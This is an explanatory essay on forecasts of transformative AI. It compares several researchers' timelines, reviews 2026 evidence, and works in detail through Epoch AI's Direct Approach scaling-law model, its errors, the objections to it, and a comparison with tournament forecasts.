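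Erdil's record does fit the pattern, though. In November 2023, *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, gave his median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs as 40 years. On the podcast with Barnett, he said about 30 years for a similar milestone. A month later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker can would arrive around 2045, 20 years away. The title of that interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, gives a longer figure than Erdil did. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier than Erdil's.

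Fully adopting the much shorter timelines of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, carried a risk. Anyone who did so in 2023 would have had to move their dates later and then earlier again. In the 2023 discussion his median for replacing remote jobs was four years, or 2027. By the start of 2026 he did not expect even a narrower milestone, the automation of coding at an AI company, until late 2029. His group, the AI Futures Project, then reported that he had moved this to mid-2028. In the group's latest update, from November 2026, all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

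### The evidence from 2026

Erdil had said that he would change his mind if models improved rapidly on a good test of agency, especially if they learned to play games they had never read about. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is close to such a test. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. At launch, people could solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to the company's models. The games are much shorter than Pokémon, but this is the sort of sudden improvement Erdil had described, and it favours Barnett's view that agency could be the next obstacle models overcome.

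Agents have also improved at real work. Patel had raised with Erdil a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour limit in March 2025 would become eight hours by December 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least that fast. Mechanize tells job applicants that writing code by hand is "too slow" and that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents. It still needs engineers, as its founders had predicted.

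Other office work has proved harder. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked ChatGPT Atlas, an earlier OpenAI agent, to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It copied some of the text to one site but handled the footnotes badly. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole job by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

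The leading AI laboratories' revenue has grown faster than Erdil first expected. In 2023 he thought they might need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By March 2025 he was calling this his most informative mistake and expected OpenAI to take in about $12 billion that year. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, though it had barely grown in two months. This is further evidence for a date earlier than Erdil's, but $50 billion is still tiny compared with the world's total wages.

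The growth that Barnett and Erdil forecast has not yet appeared. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the related stock market boom is included. He called the evidence for productivity gains "debatable and not large". This doesn't favour either forecast, because Barnett expected growth above 5% between 2035 and 2040 and Erdil expected it around 2060. Erdil also forecast that by 2030 AI would have made output about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is easier to test.

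## The Direct Approach: estimating a date from scaling laws

In December 2022, Barnett gave a median of 2037 without publishing the model behind it. A reader of *Updating my AI timelines* later identified the model as the method Barnett proposed in February 2023 in a LessWrong post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) set out the mathematics. In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive version that produced dates.

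The Direct Approach is so called because it starts from measurements of how language models improve with scale, rather than from biology, as Cotra's report did. Barnett hoped it would be a better foundation than hers, but thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI.

### How prediction error becomes a length of text

A language model predicts the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are on average. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. The rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks as developers train larger models on more data.

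Barnett and Besiroglu's main idea was that the reducible loss determines how long a model can pass for a human. Suppose a judge has to tell whether a person or the model wrote a text. A perfect judge knows exactly how likely each is to write any given sentence. For this judge, the reducible loss is the average evidence per token about who wrote the text, so halving it doubles the amount the judge has to read.

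Suppose the judge starts undecided and stops when 90% sure, the threshold in Barnett and Besiroglu's main chart. The odds are then 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. The judge picks the wrong author 10% of the time, so the average evidence in the right direction is

0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76.

Dividing this by the reducible loss *r* gives the number of tokens a perfect judge needs. People are worse judges, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied by a slowdown factor *s*. The result is the model's k-performance:

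k = 1.76 × s / r.

Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022, is a useful check on the method. Its reducible loss was about 0.25, so a perfect judge would need only 7 tokens to recognise its writing. With a slowdown of 53, a human expert would need about 380 tokens, or a few paragraphs, which seems about right for a model of that age.

### A worked example

Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific papers as the test, because AI that could do research might speed up growth enormously. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Epoch's staff gave their own estimates in an internal poll, and the middle values were about 21,000 tokens for the k-performance needed (nearly four papers) and 53 for the slowdown. The largest reducible loss that would do is therefore

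r = 1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044,

which is about 1/56 of Chinchilla's.

The next step is to find how much compute it takes to get the loss that low. For this they used the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, E is the unavoidable part, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants: A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, and the cheapest way to reach a given loss is to choose N and D so that

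α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

This splits the 0.0044 into 0.00200 for limited size and 0.00243 for limited data:

N = (406.4 / 0.00200)^(1/0.34) ≈ 4.1 × 10^15 parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.00243)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 tokens

6ND ≈ 10^35 FLOP.

At the start of 2026, no known training run had reached 10^27 FLOP, so this is at least 100 million times the compute of any known run.

The answer is extremely sensitive to the inputs. Cutting the tolerated loss to a tenth raises the compute by

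1/0.34 + 1/0.28 ≈ 6.5 orders of magnitude,

or about 3 million times. A tenfold change in either the required length or the slowdown has the same effect. Even the judge's threshold matters. A judge who must be 99% sure has to read more, so the model can get away with a larger loss, and the requirement falls to about 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP.

Together, the poll's ranges for length and slowdown imply an 80% interval about 18 orders of magnitude wide, before any adjustment. At this stage, the Direct Approach was hardly more precise than Cotra's estimate, which Barnett had criticised for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

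### Why this is a soft upper bound

The method assumes that if an expert with every available tool can't tell an AI's papers from a scientist's, the AI must be about as good at producing them. But an AI could be that good without imitating scientists, just as a program can beat everyone at Go with moves no human would play. AI might also transform the economy without automating science. Transformative AI could therefore require less training compute than the method suggests.

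The bound is soft because it holds only if the scaling law continues and the inputs are right. Epoch thought it was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, and in July 2023 started to correct for this. It took the distance between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, and multiplied it by 5/7. For the worked example:

25 + 10.06 × 5/7 ≈ 32.2, or about 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP.

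Epoch did not derive the 5/7 from anything, and using it cuts this estimate by a factor of more than 700. But the result fits Barnett's own view, which centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

Another problem at the low end was that the February version gave a 12% chance that TAI had already arrived, slightly more than its chance of arriving by 2027. Barnett didn't think this was too bad for a model built without looking at the outcome, but he and Besiroglu added a correction. They treated TAI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow. Every year without TAI is then evidence against compute requirements below the largest run so far, and weaker evidence against those slightly above it.

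### Errors in the scaling law

Epoch's description of the model gives A as 306, but the original paper has 406.4. The other constants match after rounding, so 306 looks like a copying mistake. The difference matters little, since using 306 roughly halves the compute needed in the worked example, to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. Epoch's standard deviation of 0.05 for β matters far more. Moving β by that amount in each direction gives a range of about 2 × 10^32 to 10^39 FLOP.

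In *Chinchilla Scaling*, published in April 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, including Barnett, reported a more serious problem after trying to reproduce DeepMind's fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. DeepMind's formula did not fit these points well.

One reason was that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that its fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. Stopping early made the results look so precise that actually achieving that precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

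The corrected constants are A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. In the worked example, they reduce the required compute from about 10^35 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 400. A tenfold change in tolerated loss now changes the required compute by 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, put the new constants into an Epoch notebook similar to the interactive model and also got earlier dates.

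*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the law's method for balancing model size and data. But the Direct Approach relies on the law to predict the loss itself, at 11 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that these predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows, even with the improved fitting method.

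A different formula may be more accurate. *Skaling* (2026) tested one that reduced the error on the most distant predictions by 84% when fitted to a limited set of runs, but by only about 6% when fitted to the full set. None of these tests comes close to 10^35 FLOP. In the 2024 replication, the standard error on E is 0.03, about seven times the reducible loss allowed in the example, so nobody could currently measure whether a model's loss was that close to E.

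### From compute to a date

Epoch's model says that TAI is achievable in the first year when

algorithmic progress × investment × FLOP per dollar > required FLOP.

Investment is the money spent on the largest training run, and multiplying it by FLOP per dollar gives the physical compute. Adjusting this for algorithmic progress gives effective compute. The model caps spending at a share of world output and also limits algorithmic progress. It draws a value for each uncertain input, finds the year when effective compute meets the requirement, and repeats this many times.

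A simplified version with middle values shows how the parts combine. In 2023 the largest run cost about $61 million, and a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP:

$61 million × 4 × 10^17 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose spending triples each year, roughly the middle of Epoch's revised range. Better algorithms also multiply effective compute by about 1.8 a year, and better hardware by about 1.6 if ordinary chips improve by 30% a year. Effective compute then grows about ninefold a year and reaches the adjusted requirement of 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP after about seven years, in 2030. If spending grows by only 63% a year, the middle of Epoch's earlier range, effective compute reaches the requirement in 2033.

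Barnett's unpublished model had a median of 2037. The published medians have become earlier, starting from about 2041 in the public notebook of February 2023. Later that year, Epoch's interactive model gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. The revised version gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI lists Cotra's corresponding figures as 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050.

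Much of the last revision came from two changes listed in Epoch's changelog. In October 2023, Epoch raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, and its range for algorithmic progress from 0.21–0.65 to 0.24–0.78 orders of magnitude a year. The adjustment for the soft upper bound may also have contributed, because it is unclear whether the run that gave 2036 included it.

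The new spending range is hard to justify. Epoch adopted it after switching from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones, even though the model concerns the largest runs. Epoch's figures for past growth are only 26–151% a year, and the technical appendix still has the old range. (If the new range, 146–246%, was meant as each year's spending as a percentage of the previous year's, the actual growth would be 46–146%, which fits the history much better.) The move from 2036 to 2029 is therefore weak evidence that TAI had become closer.

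These dates illustrated what happens if past trends continue. Epoch stated that they were not the authors' all-things-considered views, and Barnett's personal median for TAI was much later. The model also dates TAI to when a large enough training run becomes affordable, whether or not growth of 30% follows. Barnett said he mainly wanted to predict when language models could reason reliably over long texts, and that he found the step from there to TAI questionable. Under the definitions used here, the model's date is closer to a date for capability than for TAI.

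### Objections to the method

DeepMind trained its models on general text, mostly from the internet, but the Direct Approach applies the law to scientific papers. Loss varies with the kind of text, and how fast it falls may vary too. A model could also get better at predicting web pages without getting better at science. Barnett agreed that this was a weakness and said he had no data on scientific text. DeepMind found a similar best balance of model size and data for computer code, which is mildly reassuring, but that finding doesn't cover how fast the loss falls.

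The quantity of text is also a problem. The worked example needs more than 3 million times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 16,000 times with the corrected constants. DeepMind fitted the law to models trained on each piece of text no more than once, so the law doesn't cover what happens when developers run out of new text and start repeating it.

Several readers doubted that imitating papers amounts to making discoveries. An important new paper goes beyond earlier work, so a model that has learned the general pattern of papers might only produce competent rehashes. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, and that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably rather than to copy its training data exactly. Another reader pointed out that scientists learn by observing the world, which is why they buy so much equipment. Barnett accepted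 this and said that good AI reasoners might not have a large scientific or economic effect immediately.

This last objection is the strongest. A judge with unlimited tools could repeat the experiments and catch invented results, so a model would have to do science to fool such a judge. But the scaling law describes models that only read text, so it is not evidence that they could learn the results of experiments nobody has done.

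*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the approach elegant but objects that human judges could notice how slowly they update and correct for it. In the worked example, a judge who gave each clue 1/53 of its proper weight would be almost certainly right by the time they felt 90% sure, and would soon learn to trust themselves more. Barnett and Besiroglu had an alternative in which the judge misses 52 of every 53 clues, which gives the same average and avoids the objection.

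The reviewer also worried about a model that is nearly perfect but occasionally makes a mistake that reveals its output as machine-made, like an image generator that draws a strange hand. The average loss can hide such mistakes, and a single one can ruin a scientific paper.

The reliance on an internal poll is harder to defend, since the two polled inputs largely determine the forecast. Convergence Analysis tried other values that seemed reasonable and found that the median could move decades later. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed two tests that would have been more useful than another poll. One would measure the slowdown by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. The other would try the method on chess and Go, where people already know how much compute was enough.

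### The test with tournament forecasts

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithms with participants' forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and left the compute requirement unchanged. The tournament ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 89 experts.

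| | Epoch's 2023 inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
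| Forecasters' own chance of TAI by 2070 | n/a | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending made the most difference to the dates. But even with the superforecasters' much slower trends, the model's probability of TAI by 2070 was about 14 times theirs. Their definition of TAI can't explain the gap, because it was easier to meet than Barnett's. It required world output to pass 115% of its previous peak, while his required 130%.

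Doubt about whether growth would follow explains only part of the gap. Applying 75%, the middle of Barnett's 2025 range for this, to the superforecasters' result gives

0.53 × 0.75 ≈ 40%.

To get from 40% to 3.75%, they must have thought that TAI would need far more compute than the model assumes, that more compute would not be enough, or that growth was much less likely to follow. The institute thought they would probably reject the model's assumptions.

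### How the inputs compare with later training runs

The forecasters' spending inputs were too low from the start. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $61 million.

Epoch's inputs fit the record of known training runs better. With them, the simplified calculation puts the largest run of 2025 at about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and no known run had reached 10^27 by January 2026. Epoch's older spending range gives about 2 × 10^26, which is also consistent with the record, so this comparison can't show which range was right.

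Algorithmic progress is harder to check, because Epoch based its rate on computer vision and developers now improve language models in ways the scaling law doesn't cover. They train the models by reinforcement learning and let them reason for longer before answering, both of which take a lot of compute. The evidence so far suggests that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as tripling the compute it uses per answer. Because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than resemblance to human writing, it could also produce a model that can do research well, but whose papers are easy to recognise as a machine's, long before the loss fell to 0.0044.

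Researchers have also started to predict abilities without using the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) that a simple formula could predict scores on several popular benchmarks from the amount of compute used in training. This method needs neither the imaginary judge nor the poll, but someone would still have to decide which score amounts to transformative AI.
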